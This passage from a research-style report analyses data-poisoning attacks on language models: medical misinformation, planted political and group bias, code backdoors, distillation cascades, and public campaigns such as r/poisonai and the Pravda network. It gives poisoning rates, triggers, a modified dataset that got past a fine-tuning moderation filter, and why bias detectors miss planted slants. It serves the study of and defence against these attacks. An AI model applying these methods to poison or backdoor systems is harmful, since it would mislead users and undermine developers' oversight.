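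These models had not been instruction-tuned, so the team could not ask them questions. Instead, the team gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as a disease name followed by "treatment", and had it generate at least 30 more tokens at a temperature of 0.7. People then judged whether hundreds of these passages were medically harmful. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, as TechSpot reports, about medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

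In a second experiment, the team trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens and planted false claims about vaccines at lower and lower rates. The lowest rate that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001%, or about 2,000 articles totaling about a million tokens. That is roughly two and a half times as much text as the 250 documents that produced the gibberish backdoor.

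The size of the effect is less clear than its existence. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content", while TechSpot gives a total of over 7% at the same poisoning rate. The 4.8 must mean percentage points, because detecting a relative rise of 4.8%, say from 6.7% to 7.0%, would have taken tens of thousands of passages per model, and the reviewers read hundreds. If both press figures come from the same comparison, the clean model produced harmful text in 2% to 3% of passages and the poisoned one in a little over 7%.

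That is a serious change for a medical tool, but the phrase "whole thing becomes compromised" in Tangermann's headline greatly exaggerates it. The attack also did not involve any commercial model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the research took place, says the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the supplement describes only models that the team trained itself.

Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. The estimate assumes that the poisoning rate needed stays at 0.001% as the corpus grows, which was not true for triggers in the 72-model study. The assumption is more reasonable for vaccines, since a larger corpus also contains more honest text about them, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

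The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on benchmarks. The team used five medical tests (MedQA, two similar question sets, and the clinical knowledge and professional medicine parts of a broad exam called MMLU) and two general tests of language and common sense. This is partly because the scores are averages and few of the questions concern the attacked topics. The models' weakness is probably another reason. Language models of this size usually do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

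The team tried three common remedies on poisoned models: adding an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplying relevant PubMed abstracts with the prompt, and fine-tuning a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. These were weak tests, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because a model without instruction tuning has not learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, and the retrieval test used only nine different abstracts. With harmful text in 7% of passages, reviewers would also need to read about 500 passages from each model to be reasonably sure of detecting even a remedy that halved that rate.

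### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

Since these remedies had not worked, Alber and colleagues proposed checking what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triplets such as "drug A, may treat, disease B". They used BIOS, a graph of 416,302 triplets linking 21,706 medical concepts, which its makers extracted automatically from PubMed.

The check first uses GPT-4 to extract the medical claims from a passage and write each as a triplet of two concepts and the relationship between them. A smaller model trained on PubMed searches then converts the words into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for similar meanings, and finds the nearest matching concepts and relationship in the graph. The claim passes if the graph contains the resulting triplet; otherwise, the check flags it as potentially harmful. A separate program detects negations,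 because the matching step tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat".

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall, R), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision, P). The abstract reports the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), as an F1 score of 85.7%.

The published figures also allow a calculation that makes the check look much less useful. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all passages it classified correctly, was 78.1%. If π is the proportion of harmful passages in the test set, then

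1 − accuracy = π × [(1 − R) + R × (1/P − 1)],

which gives π ≈ 0.71. The test set therefore consisted mostly of harmful passages, and the check must have wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A program that flagged every passage without reading it would have scored an F1 of about 83%.

In ordinary use, harmful passages are much rarer. If 7% of a model's output were harmful, as in the vaccine experiment, only about one flag in nine would be correct. Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, because the check cannot distinguish a true claim missing from the graph from a false one. When the team replaced the graph with a large medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health that contains few relationships between concepts, the check recognised only about 11% of true relationships.

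The approach is still useful because it requires no knowledge of the attack and also catches ordinary errors. With a more complete graph, it could flag claims for a human reviewer to look up. At the published error rates, it would block too much good advice to run unattended.

### Stronger models on the same exams

A fairer test of whether medical benchmarks can detect poisoning needs a model that scores well on them. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scores about 80% on MedQA, on notes about real patients paired with either sound or harmful recommendations. They trained one poisoned version to discourage vaccination, another to recommend dangerous drug combinations, and a third to order unnecessary scans. They then tested the models on about 200 further patient notes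 and three medical question sets.

| Goal of the poisoned version | Targeted behaviour, clean → poisoned | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | Recommends a vaccine: 99.5% → 20.4% | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Recommend dangerous drug combinations | Recommends one: 0.5% → 60.2% | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| Order unnecessary scans | Recommends an MRI scan: 45.5% → 97.0% | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

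Yang and colleagues' description of the exam scores as being on the same level is nearly right, but the vaccine attack lowered the MedMCQA score by 3.7 points. That is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drug attack lowered the PubMedQA score by 6.5 points, but this larger drop is weaker evidence that poisoning reduces accuracy. The three clean models differed from one another by up to 6.1 points on that test, so fine-tuning for different tasks can change the score by about as much.

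The experiment confirms that a model can keep most of its exam performance while giving harmful advice. The fine-tuning sets in the table contained only harmful answers, so the experiment does not show that a small share of poisoned data would have the same effect. In further runs with mixed data, the harm increased with the poisoned share, and for some kinds of scan it levelled off only when around 75% of the data was poisoned. An attacker would therefore need to control most of a dataset, as a malicious vendor might, to get effects this strong.

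### Ten examples in a thousand

Fine-tuning attacks can work with much less poisoned data if the attacker has a simpler goal. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and ten poisoned examples of another task. In the main experiment, that task was to write a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems mentioned a particular year, animal, place or person. The attack succeeded if a fine-tuned model mentioned the same thing, or in some versions anything of the same kind, in new poems.

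On average, 38.8% of the new poems contained the planted content. With the most effective version of the attack for each model, the figure exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. Only 0.47% of outputs for other tasks contained the planted content, and scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of one point. Unlike Wan and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility.

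Some models learned a general rule from very few examples. In one version, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years. The fine-tuned models used 39 different years on average, 82% of which appeared in no poisoned example.

The nominal poisoning rate here was 1%, but the clean examples included no poems, so all the poetry in the fine-tuning data was poisoned. This is the extreme case of the invented drug example, with h equal to zero and a local share of 100%. A real dataset would usually also contain honest examples of the same task, and Sun and colleagues did not measure how much these would weaken the attack.

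The attack weakened when the user's request left the model less freedom. Titles averaged only three words. Average success fell to 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary of about 35 words into a story, and to 12.3% when it had to build a story around a list of facts averaging 56 words. The benchmark doesn't include questions with one right answer, which leave a model even less freedom, and a stray mention of 1997 in a poem isn't an error. PoisonForge shows how well an effect can be confined to one task, but it doesn't show whether ten examples would be enough to make a model give the wrong dose of a drug.

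Nearly all these results come from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. When Sun and colleagues updated all the weights, average attack success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer trainable weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. Since a higher learning rate made GPT-3.5 Turbo much easier to poison, the learning rate alone might explain much of the gap.

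### Whether rare cases suffer by accident

In the experiments on vaccines, drugs and poems, the attackers chose to damage rare cases, though people sometimes describe such damage as a natural side effect of poisoning. The attackers wrote poisoned data about one subject or task, and the model's behavior changed on that subject or task.

An attacker who spreads poison evenly over a corpus isn't targeting rare subjects, and proportion alone gives no reason to expect the poison to hurt them more than common ones. If 0.1% of all statements are false, about 0.1% of the statements on each subject are false, whether the subject is popular or obscure.

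However, chance makes the damage to rare facts more uneven. Scattered poison makes up the same share of the documents about common and rare facts, on average. A fact that appears in 5,000 documents will have about five false versions, which hardly matter. Of the facts that appear in only five documents each, 99.5% will have no false version, but the other 0.5% will have at least one, so at least 20% of the documents about them will be poisoned.

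Nobody seems to have tested directly whether poisoning harms accuracy more on rare topics. Alber and colleagues could compare attacked with unattacked topics, but they did not vary the amount of honest text on a topic while keeping the poison fixed. Halder and colleagues measured average perplexity over clean text, which can't show whether performance fell faster on obscure subjects. Language models also make more mistakes about rare facts without any poisoning, because they have read less about them, so a model's weakness on rare diseases is not by itself a reason for its developer to suspect an attack.

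In the medical experiments, false articles about ten topics also made the models less reliable on other medical topics. In PoisonForge, the poisoning barely spread to other tasks. The difference may come from the dose, which was very large in the first medical experiment, or from how closely the other subjects resembled the target. A false article about one drug necessarily contains claims about diseases, side effects and other drugs, whereas a poem that mentions Guatemala has little to do with translation.

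There is little evidence that small amounts of poison cause a general decline in large models, although Halder and colleagues measured harm from untargeted poison in controlled experiments. In the first experiment by Alber and colleagues, false medical text made up as much as 1% of the training data, but the models' scores on two general tests did not noticeably change. The clearest drop in an exam score, 3.7 points for GPT-4o, came after fine-tuning on entirely harmful data.

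### Attempts against real systems

Poison Fountain, one of two public campaigns to damage the models that companies deploy, began in January 2026 and spreads faulty code through links that website owners hide in their pages. Landymore reports that one of its organisers told the technology site The Register that members work for major US AI companies. The campaign would need a very large amount of faulty code to succeed. If a corpus contained a trillion tokens of code, poisoning 1% of it would take ten billion tokens of faulty code that survived the developer's filters.

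Code is also poorly suited to this purpose. Public code already contains many accidental bugs, and models still learn to program from it. Developers can run code to see whether it works, which they can't do with a claim about a vaccine, and many use automated tests in post-training to reward models for working programs. Poisoned code could still do some harm, especially in little-used programming languages, where there is less good code to outweigh the bad.

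The other campaign is a Reddit group called r/poisonai, which some coverage shortens to r/poison. Its members post invented news, hoping that AI companies will collect it. The group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because "it is clearly satire".

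Despite the headline, AdNews reports no measured loss of ability in any model. Neither does Landymore, and no such measurement appears to be public for either campaign. Measuring a loss would require comparing a model trained with the campaign's material to one trained without it, and only a developer could produce both. A model that keeps improving might still be slightly worse than it would have been without that material. The lack of a known loss is therefore consistent with either complete failure or an effect too small to notice.

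The best-known success of r/poisonai almost certainly involved no training. In June 2026, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to a coordinated effort by the group, whose members had been posting that Vice President JD Vance had rabies and had infected Trump, and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the posts, which makes it sound as if the model had been trained on them.

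The posts are very unlikely to have caused the error through training, because Dellinger's article appeared on June 25, only 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. One of these companies would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it, and DuckDuckGo would then have had to adopt it, all in less than three weeks. A search feature that fetches current web pages and has a model summarise them could make the same mistake within minutes. The error also appears to have gone by August, and removing the posts from the search results or ranking other pages above them would have been enough to fix it.

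The false summary doesn't count as data poisoning under the narrower definition, because the model's weights didn't change. It does support a point in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for health systems, that for tools that retrieve documents, hostile content encountered during use is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data.

The same posts could still end up in a later training corpus. They would probably have no effect on what a model learned about him, because he is one of the most written-about people alive and the corpus would also contain an enormous amount of honest text about him. A few hundred equally false posts about a rarely prescribed drug would be more likely to have an effect, because there would be far less honest text to outweigh them.

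## Political bias and bias against groups of people

An attacker can change how a model describes a politician, a party or a group of people without planting any false statements. Such a change is harder to check for than a false claim about a drug, because there is no reference for the correct tone.

### What counts as planted bias

Planted bias is a shift in a model's tone, stance or treatment of people that results from poisoning. The comparison is always with the same model trained without the poison. If F is the share of a model's answers about a politician that are favourable, the planted bias is

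F(poisoned model) − F(clean model).

Bias between groups takes two subtractions. If T_A and T_B are average scores for how a model treats groups A and B, the planted gap is

(T_A − T_B in the poisoned model) − (T_A − T_B in the clean model).

The formula has to include the clean model because clean models are not neutral. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handle matching topics from opposing political sides unequally, both in how they frame them and in how much help they give.

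Bias differs from factual error because a biased model can still get every fact right. For example, it may describe a senator as "embattled" and her opponent as "seasoned" without making a false claim. If it claims that she voted for a bill she opposed, the voting record can disprove it. In their pretraining experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted both product preferences, which are a form of bias, and factual errors, and both persisted after post-training.

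Bias can also come from ordinary training text, without an attacker, or from the developer's choices, which a government sometimes dictates. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a model's region of origin influences its answers through its training data, supported languages and moderation rules, and these influences are hard to separate. From outside, these sources of bias look much like poisoning, so a slant in a deployed model is weak evidence of it.

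### How acceptable examples add up to a slant

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 answers about a politician, half of them favourable, and an attacker adds 100 critical ones. Any of these could have appeared in a newspaper. Favourable answers now make up 25% of the total, and training moves the model towards that proportion. If s is the local share of poison, as in the drug example, and a fraction f of the honest answers are favourable, the favourable share falls from f to

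f × (1 − s).

Researchers who study classifiers call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning because every added example has a correct label. The added examples do harm by making the training data unbalanced.

Most fine-tuning sets cover unrelated subjects, such as customer service, and contain no answers about the politician except the attacker's. In that case s is 100%, and only the model's earlier training counteracts the hostile answers. Because these answers share an attitude but differ in their facts and wording, weight updates towards the attitude add up, while updates towards particular facts partly cancel out. This probably explains why models show the same attitude when answering questions that the attacker never wrote.

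This also makes the attack difficult to moderate. Criticism of a politician is ordinary speech, so a reviewer who judges examples one at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

Two earlier lines of work led to these attacks. In 2022, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced "spinning", in which a trigger word makes a model slant its output, and warned of "propaganda-as-a-service". Their attacker controlled the whole training process, as Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. The second line of work, virtual prompt injection, requires only poisoned fine-tuning examples. It makes the model behave as if somebody had added a hidden instruction, such as "be negative", to every question on a chosen topic.

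### Hostile answers about Hillary Clinton

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tested such an attack on a commercial model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They generated 60 questions about Hillary Clinton, split equally among the viewpoints of an undecided voter, a voter leaning against her and a conspiracy theorist. They had a model answer the questions in the role of an AI that promotes Republican talking points and endorses conspiracy theories. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 on 2,269 ordinary examples plus 15, 30 or 60 of these answers.

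To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 write 20 new questions about Clinton and used a later version of GPT-4 to rate the answers.

| Hostile examples | Share of the data | Positive answers | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not fine-tuned) | – | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The result for 30 examples is clear. The result for 15 is much weaker than it looks, because the rise in negative answers from 5% to 30% is a rise from one answer to six out of 20. If the two models had been equally likely to answer negatively, a difference at least that large would occur about 9% of the time. Positive answers fell only from 13 to 12, so if the 15 examples had any effect, it was mostly to turn neutral answers into negative ones.

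Pelrine and colleagues got similar results with Donald Trump as the target, and the fine-tuning did not damage GPT-4's general performance. They also point out that a model could pick up the same slant without an attacker, if a company fine-tunes it on user conversations and a few of those users dislike a politician.

The poisoned answers in this experiment were extreme, and many repeated conspiracy theories, so they were false as well as politically slanted. In a related test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on conspiracy theories in general. When they asked about new topics in the same words as the training questions, only 6.6% of its open-ended answers were truthful, compared with 100% before fine-tuning. When they reworded the request to ask for accurate information, 60% were truthful, so a tester who used only that wording would have seen a much milder problem.

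### Twenty-four open models and one exception

The largest study of planted political bias is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, drawn from two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. They also tested four OpenAI models.

Each model learned from 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, or at most 100 examples. There were three datasets:

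- **Political bias.** Claude 3, an Anthropic model, wrote 150 questions about Joe Biden and answered them as a Fox News personality might. The researchers kept 50 questions for testing and mixed the others with passages from books.
- **Harmful requests.** The same kind of book passages hid helpful answers to requests that a model should refuse.
- **A code backdoor.** The examples contained safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole if it gave 2025.

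The political dataset simulates a case where a company wants a balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean one way. This doesn't meet the definition of data poisoning because nobody intends harm, but an attacker who supplied the same articles would get the same model.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes through its dataset. After each pass, another model scored its answers for hostility to Biden, or for the corresponding fault in the other two experiments. The researchers subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning and called the difference the learned score.

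GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant political bias, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o ended close to the maximum score. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini before the researchers could test it. The same system blocked both GPT-4o models after training on harmful requests. However, it allowed a modified version of that data, and GPT-4o refused only 4% of harmful prompts after training on it. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the 2% poisoning rate.

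Political slant was easier to plant than a year-dependent backdoor. This makes sense because the hostile answers all train the model toward the same slant, whereas the code examples train it to behave in opposite ways depending on the year in the prompt.

#### Size and susceptibility

For the open models, Bowen and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the learned score to the logarithm of the number of weights, allowing for differences between series and poisoning rates. A positive slope means larger models learned more from the same poisoned data.

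| Dataset | Slope after five passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if model size made no difference. Assuming natural logarithms, a slope of 0.040 means that a model ten times larger learned about 0.09 more political bias, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is modest, and it did not reach statistical significance until the fourth pass through the data.

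Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, with an estimated slope for political bias of −0.141, or about 0.32 less learned bias for a tenfold increase in size. Choosing the most unusual of eight series after seeing the results exaggerates how unusual it is. The estimate is already corrected for this, and the probability that the true slope was negative was still above 99.9%.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 might differ because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 was more susceptible than other models of its size, so the series may have an unusually susceptible small model rather than unusually robust large ones. Without Gemma 2, the slope was significant for all three datasets after nearly every pass. But leaving out an exception makes a trend look stronger, and other developers may have trained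 their models in whatever way made Gemma 2 different.

Newer experiments don't settle the matter. Model size made no significant difference in PoisonForge. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, shifted preferences by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest pretrained model and 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model was also trained on about twenty times as much text, and therefore twenty times as much poison, so this result isn't clear support for Bowen and colleagues. After instruction tuning, the shifts were 1.8 and 2.3 points.

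#### What carries over to newer models

The GPT models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Thirty examples were enough to bias GPT-4 against a politician, but that does not mean they would bias a current commercial model. The number needed depends on the learning rate, the other training data and which datasets the provider's moderation accepts, and the provider can change all of these without telling anyone.

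In PoisonForge (2026), ten poisoned examples were still enough to change what open models put in their poems. Phan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models treat opposing political topics more equally, and the improvement extended to tests they had not trained for. If post-training can remove a political slant this broadly while keeping a model helpful, it can presumably add one too.

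There is less reason to expect a strong effect from poisoned web pages. Graf and colleagues planted brand comparisons, such as Boeing against Airbus, in three formats. The least conspicuous format, plain text without question-and-answer labels, worked as well as the others before instruction tuning. After tuning, it left a shift of 9.0 points in the smallest model and none in the largest. Ordinary conversation data rarely covers such comparisons, so developers who deliberately train for political balance might remove a planted political slant even more thoroughly, but the experiment did not test this.

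### Bias against groups of people

The evidence on planted bias against groups is much thinner than on political bias.

The idea of poisoning a model to bias it against a group comes from attacks on classifiers. Suppose a bank's loan classifier wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in every group. An attacker adds training records that falsely label reliable borrowers from one minority as defaulters, which raises the rate for that minority to 40%. If the minority makes up 5% of creditworthy applicants, the overall rate of wrong rejections rises only to 11.5%. Researchers call this a fairness attack because the attacker aims to create a gap between groups. The subpopulation attack by Jagielski and colleagues is also a fairness attack when the attacker chooses the group by race, sex or age.

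Researchers have to measure bias against a group across a language model's responses, because the model doesn't make a single decision they can check. The questions may be about the group, or they may come from someone whose way of writing shows that they belong to it.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with toxic replies based on ten racial stereotypes. They mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs into roughly 4,000 or 15,000 clean fine-tuning examples. The dialect is the trigger, so AAVE speakers can activate it by writing as they normally do. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models the same prompts in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the toxicity of the replies with an automatic classifier.

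The table shows the average toxicity for AAVE and standard prompts in two Llama 3.2 models.

| Poisoned / clean examples | 1 billion weights: AAVE, standard | 3 billion weights: AAVE, standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4,000 | 0.6, 0.3 | 5.3, 0.8 |
| 4 / about 4,000 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.8, 1.7 |
| 40 / about 4,000 | 8.0, 1.8 | 3.4, 1.2 |
| 200 / about 4,000 | 23.8, 11.5 | 35.1, 4.5 |
| 50 / 15,000 | 1.0, 0.6 | 16.6, 0.4 |
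| 100 / 15,000 | 4.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 200 / 15,000 | 66.1, 7.4 | 2.4, 1.8 |

Mixing 200 poisoned examples into 15,000 clean ones widened the gap in the smaller model by 58.4 points. But the same dataset narrowed the gap in the larger model from 4.5 points to 0.6, and the larger model's gap shrank in four of its six poisoned runs.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models amplify the bias. Their figures don't support this, because the larger model was more toxic towards AAVE than the smaller one at only three of the six poisoning levels. Adding clean data while keeping 200 poisoned examples made the smaller model far worse and the larger one far better. These opposite changes suggest that results vary a lot between training runs, so the experiment would need repeated runs to separate that variation from the effect of the poison.

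The researchers also had GPT-4o check the replies for stereotypes. At every poisoning level, it found them in 32% to 42% of the replies that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights gave to AAVE prompts, with no upward trend from 4 to 200 poisoned examples. There is no figure for the unpoisoned model, so GPT-4o might find stereotypes this often in any replies.

The poisoned Llama models produced racial slurs on request, which the clean models had refused to do, even though the poisoned data contained no slurs. Fine-tuning may have weakened the models' refusals, allowing them to produce slurs they had learned in pretraining. In that case, some of the measured bias was already present in the clean model, and the poisoning only exposed it. This explanation needs a proper test.

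### Slant that grows from one model to the next

Companies often build small, cheap models by distillation, training a "student" on a larger "teacher" model's answers. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether a bias planted in the teacher would pass to the student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 9 billion weights on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. In 25 of these examples, which were poisoned, a summary of product reviews recommended a fictitious shop. The poisoned teacher promoted the shop in 69.4% of new review summaries. A student with 2 billion weights, trained only on the teacher's answers, promoted it in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned the shop in other tasks.

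The difference between 69.4% and 76.9% is within the variation between the three runs, but the student's figure was also higher in all three other teacher-student pairings tested. The difference was much clearer on unfamiliar tasks. In a version with 50 poisoned examples drawn from many tasks, the teacher promoted the shop in 5.6% of answers on unfamiliar tasks and the student in 33.4%.

The number of biased examples probably explains much of this growth. The teacher learned from 50, while the student saw roughly 3,450, because about 69% of the 5,000 teacher answers it learned from promoted the shop. A company that distils a poisoned model greatly increases the number of biased examples without knowing it.

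Chaudhari and colleagues tested harmless biases, none of which concerned politics or groups of people. They explain that their organisations' rules prevented them from testing political narratives. One teacher model set children's poems in the United States 76.0% of the time, and its student model did so 89.0% of the time. Another teacher added meat dishes to summaries of recipe reviews 46.8% of the time, and its student 72.4%. Like political slant, these biases have no fixed wording, and a reader could take any single case for a matter of taste. It is an open question whether a student would pick up hostility to a politician or an ethnic group as easily, since developers train models to avoid hostility but not to avoid harmless preferences like these.

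### Why such bias is hard to notice

A tester can look up whether a claim about a drug is true. But people who know all the facts still disagree about whether a president handled the economy well, and a tester's idea of a neutral answer depends on the tester's politics.

Comparing a model's answers to matched requests avoids part of this problem. Phan and colleagues use pairs of prompts on counterpart topics from opposing sides. They compare the two answers on two measures, one for rhetoric and framing and one for depth and engagement. A tester only has to judge whether essays about comparable politicians are equally warm, not how warm they should be. But someone still has to choose the pairs, and a difference between the answers doesn't show what caused it.

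Answering that question requires a clean version of the model for comparison. Researchers have one because they planted the poison themselves, but users never do. A developer usually has only the previous model, which differs from the new one in many ways, and training another copy of a large model without the suspicious data would be very expensive.

Automatic bias detectors help little because they look for offensive language. Chaudhari and colleagues ran three on their planted advertisements. A toxicity classifier scored both clean and poisoned answers at 0%. A tool that measures attitudes towards people rated 61.4% of the clean answers as negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones, so the advertising made the text look less biased. A third tool, which searches for hurtful phrases, found almost no difference. The researchers also asked a language model to rate the examples for any kind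 of bias, and it gave clean and poisoned text indistinguishable scores.

#### How many answers a test needs

Even with a clean copy for comparison, small shifts take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a clean model gives favourable answers about a politician 50% of the time and a poisoned one 55%. The number of answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

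where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers from each model.

Detecting a shift from 50% to 70% would take 90 answers, while detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800. By the same formula, Pelrine and colleagues would have needed 32 questions, not 20, for a reasonable chance of detecting a rise in negative answers from 5% to 30%.

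Detecting bias between groups takes more answers. The planted gap is calculated from four averages, for two groups in each of two models, which doubles the number of answers needed for each average. Detecting a planted gap of five points takes about 3,100 answers per average, or 12,500 in all.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but they are not if a tester asks the same question many times. Twenty answers to one question give a good estimate of how the model responds to that question, but little information about how it responds to others. Asking both models the same varied set of questions helps, because differences between questions then largely cancel out.

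A developer also doesn't know whom an attacker has targeted. Testing 1,000 public figures with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms in a clean model. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%, the developer would need roughly 4,770 answers per model for each person, up from 1,560, for a total of 9.5 million. A computer can generate that many, but another model would have to judge them, and its political bias would affect the result.

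A single user is very unlikely to notice, because someone who asks ten questions about the politician will get, on average, 0.5 more favourable answers than before the poisoning. Across millions of users, the same shift could still matter to the attacker.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to slant deployed chatbots comes from the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for truth. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Published counts range from about 150 sites to more than 190. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing of its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

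The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the articles were probably intended for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

#### Two audits with different results

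A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit of ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked each chatbot about 15 false stories that the network had spread, using three different styles of question, and collected 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of them. They debunked it in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%, according to The Decoder.

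In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for relying on obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. They ran their own test on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using 13 prompts four times each from each of two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and most of these treated the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation.

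Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That argument is weaker than their data. Flooding the web works best on subjects with little honest text, whether the text reaches a model through training or through search, so successful grooming would also produce a concentration on obscure subjects. The network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, so it may not be choosing these subjects deliberately, but it still fills the voids.

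The study gives good reason to doubt that a third of ordinary answers contain Russian disinformation. NewsGuard's figure comes from questions built around 15 false stories, and people rarely ask such questions. The 5% figure also has limits, because it comes from 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, and a different 13 could have given a very different result.

Both audits also measured false claims rather than tone, so neither would have detected a chatbot that rejected every false story but still described the war in Ukraine from a Russian point of view.

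#### Training or live search

Most of the direct evidence points to live search. A chatbot that cites a current web page has normally just retrieved it, and Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Their audit appeared on 6 March 2025 and included some false stories from as late as February, so training is as unlikely to explain those stories as it was to explain the DuckDuckGo error.

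Search engines return pages from Russian propaganda sites. *SWARM* (2026) is a collection of search results on 20 Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, gathered with both neutral and slanted queries. Of the 2,183 pages in the released set, 15% came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda.

In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, however, only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have relied on other websites, on its training or on nothing at all. The study's results can't show which, though a comparison with web search switched off would have helped.

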